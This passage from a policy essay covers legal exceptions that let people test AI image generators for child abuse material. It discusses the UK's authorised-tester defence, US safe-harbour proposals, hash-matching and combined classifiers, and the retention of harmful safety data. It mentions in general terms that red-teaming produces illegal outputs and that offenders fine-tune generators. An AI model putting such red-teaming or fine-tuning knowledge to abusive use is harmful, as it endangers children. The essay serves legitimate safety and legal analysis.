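An earlier version of the bill covered only image generators for child abuse material. The final list of offences also covers extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and guides to abusing children. AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and works to remove them, could become authorised testers, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Officials in government departments could also be authorised.

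Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects a tester only once the minister has made regulations, Parliament has approved them, and the minister has authorised that tester. The minister does not appear to have made any regulations yet, so a British developer who tests an image generator for this material probably faces the same legal risk as before.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. That offence was also not yet in force in the August 2026 version of the Act. The government says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and won't criminalise AI developers.

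The defence covers testing, but it is doubtful whether it covers training. Suppose an authorised tester gets a model to produce illegal images, and the developer wants to keep them as labelled examples for a classifier. Section 111 includes activities "in connection with" testing, but training a classifier has a different purpose from finding out what a generator can do. The regulations could settle this, though only within the limits of the Act.

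Some campaigners want testing to be mandatory, not just permitted. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, has called for this, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that testing before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of open models that offenders run on their own computers.

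### The United States

American developers had no comparable exception in January 2026, when Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, called for one in the *New York Times*. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had just caused a scandal by generating sexualised images of people without their consent. Pfefferkorn, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, argues that companies are afraid to test their models because US law doesn't adequately protect well-meaning testers or correctly distinguish them from malicious users.

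US law on the images themselves is also less uniform than Britain's. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, Pfefferkorn (2024) explains that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated abuse images as speech but not others, such as faked pornographic images of real teenage girls. A tester can't be sure which kind a model will produce. British law has no such protection, a difference Gullon-Scott (2026) explores in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*.

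Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from prosecution if they test responsibly. The Justice Department set a partial precedent in 2022 when it moved to protect "good-faith" computer security researchers, as Newser notes.

AI companies could solve part of the problem themselves. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argues for protecting outside researchers, whose tests often break a company's terms of service. A company can promise not to sue these researchers or close their accounts, but it can't promise that prosecutors won't charge them, so voluntary protection isn't enough for tests that might produce illegal images.

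A safe harbour also helps only if companies want to test their models. Pixel Envy's writer supports Pfefferkorn's proposal but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer.

### Building safeguards without the images

Developers can build some safeguards without collecting illegal images. The most established method is hash matching. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. An authorised body that lawfully holds known abuse images calculates their hashes and shares the list, H. A developer calculates the hash h(x) of each image x in a training corpus and removes the image if

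h(x) ∈ H

that is, if its hash is on the list. Nobody at the company has to look at the image, and the list contains only codes. (The company may have downloaded the image before checking it, though, so matching doesn't remove every legal risk.)

British police keep a database of known abuse images with millions of unique files. Border officers can scan a phone for these files in about 15 seconds, according to the government's factsheet. A match alerts the officer without showing the image. Smaller companies can use tools such as IWF's *Image Intercept*, and the UK regulator Ofcom has extended hash matching to more websites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

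Such checks matter because a major dataset used to train AI models contained abuse images, as David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, documented. But hash matching finds only known images. The border scan misses anything that isn't yet in the police database, and a new image from an AI model won't be on any list. A developer can therefore use hashes to clean a corpus but not to judge what the finished model produces.

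Removing every known abuse image may not be enough, because image generators can apparently combine harmless elements into unsafe pictures, as in the experiments by Friedrich and colleagues. A developer can reduce this risk by also removing related legal material, such as adult sexual content, or pictures of children if the model is meant to produce adult content. Filtering should work better here than it does for hate, because generated nudity depends more on the training data.

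As with biology and protein models, though, fine-tuning can restore what the developer removed. Offenders already fine-tune ordinary image generators on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Some methods for making a model resist such fine-tuning require training on the task they are meant to block, which the law largely prohibits when that task is generating abuse images.

For a text chatbot, developers can write requests that the model should refuse, since a request needn't contain an image. An image classifier is harder to train. Synthetic data is the usual substitute for examples that are too dangerous to collect, but synthetic abuse images are also illegal in Britain. A developer could instead combine two classifiers trained on legal images, one for sexual content and one for apparent age. If each caught 95% of the relevant cases and their errors were independent, together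 they would catch about 90%. But nobody could check that figure without access to illegal images, which is a good reason to let a few authorised bodies do the testing.

Much of this could happen without new research. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes the science of child safety as comparatively mature and lists the main constraints as adoption, common standards and safeguards that are hard to remove. AISI and the child protection group Thorn have published a protocol that covers training, release, hosting and moderation (Thorn, 2025).

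### Two ways to design an exception

| | Article 4a | UK testing defence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detecting and correcting bias | Testing whether technology was made for, or can be used for, creating prohibited material |
| Who may use it | Any provider or user of an AI system that meets the conditions | Only people the minister authorises |
| Security | Set out in the law | Left to the regulations or the minister's conditions |
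| Deletion | Once the bias is corrected, or earlier if the retention period ends | Left to the regulations or the minister's conditions |
| Records | Reasons why sensitive data was necessary | Left to the regulations or the minister's conditions |

Article 4a lets a company decide for itself whether it meets the conditions. This is quick and open to companies of any size, but a company may learn only from a later investigation that its processing wasn't strictly necessary.

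The British system requires permission in advance. An authorised tester will know what they are allowed to do, and the minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations may also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. The Home Office wanted to leave the details to regulations because AI changes quickly and the conditions are likely to be technical. Testers have to wait for authorisation and may have to pay a fee, since the regulations can require them to cover the government's costs.

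The difference is suited to the kinds of data involved. Companies across Europe may need to check for bias, and a ministry couldn't sensibly approve every check, whereas very few organisations need to produce illegal images of children, and a careless organisation would cause severe harm.

### Would harmful safety data need its own exception?

The main argument for a similar clause for harmful safety data is legal certainty. In Britain, legal risk was enough to discourage tests that the government wanted. Breaking a data quality rule is much less serious than possessing abuse images, so the deterrent is weaker. But the purposive reading of Article 10 is untested, so a cautious company might still delete its examples of abuse.

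A written exception would probably help most in China, where it is hard to infer a purpose from the flat ban on known risk content in fine-tuning data.

One objection is that "safety data" could become an excuse for careless collection, which is the worry behind the strict reading of Article 10. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* raises the same concern about sensitive data, which organisations could collect under the pretext of correcting bias. Lawmakers could limit this abuse by requiring every harmful item to have a label or suitable reply and a record of its purpose from the time of collection, both of which raw forum posts would lack.

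A clause that listed only refusals and classifiers might lead a regulator to conclude that every other use of harmful text was forbidden. Developers have reasons to use such text in other forms. The 4chan experiment used unlabelled posts, and the rejected answers in preference data have no suitable reply of their own. If regulators already interpret the rules by their purpose, the clause could leave developers with less freedom than they had before.

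Copying the conditions of Article 4a would also work badly. Developers need their refusal data again for the next model, so they can't delete it once the first one behaves well. A ban on sharing would rule out public datasets such as WildJailbreak, which let outsiders check what a safety dataset contains. Requiring developers to try synthetic data first is more reasonable, but WildGuardMix shows that adding a small number of real requests can make a classifier much better.

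For Article 10, official guidance would therefore be better than a new exception. The Commission could confirm in its planned guidelines that harmful examples are acceptable when the system's purpose requires them, and explain what records it expects. It could revise the guidelines as the evidence changes. Guidance can't legalise possessing child abuse images, so testing for those requires a law like the British one, with regulations that bring it into effect.

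Instructions for weapons fall between these cases. Much of the text is legal to hold, but a leak could be dangerous. Access controls like those in Article 4a would suit such a collection, but early deletion would leave the developer without the documents it needs to build the next filter.
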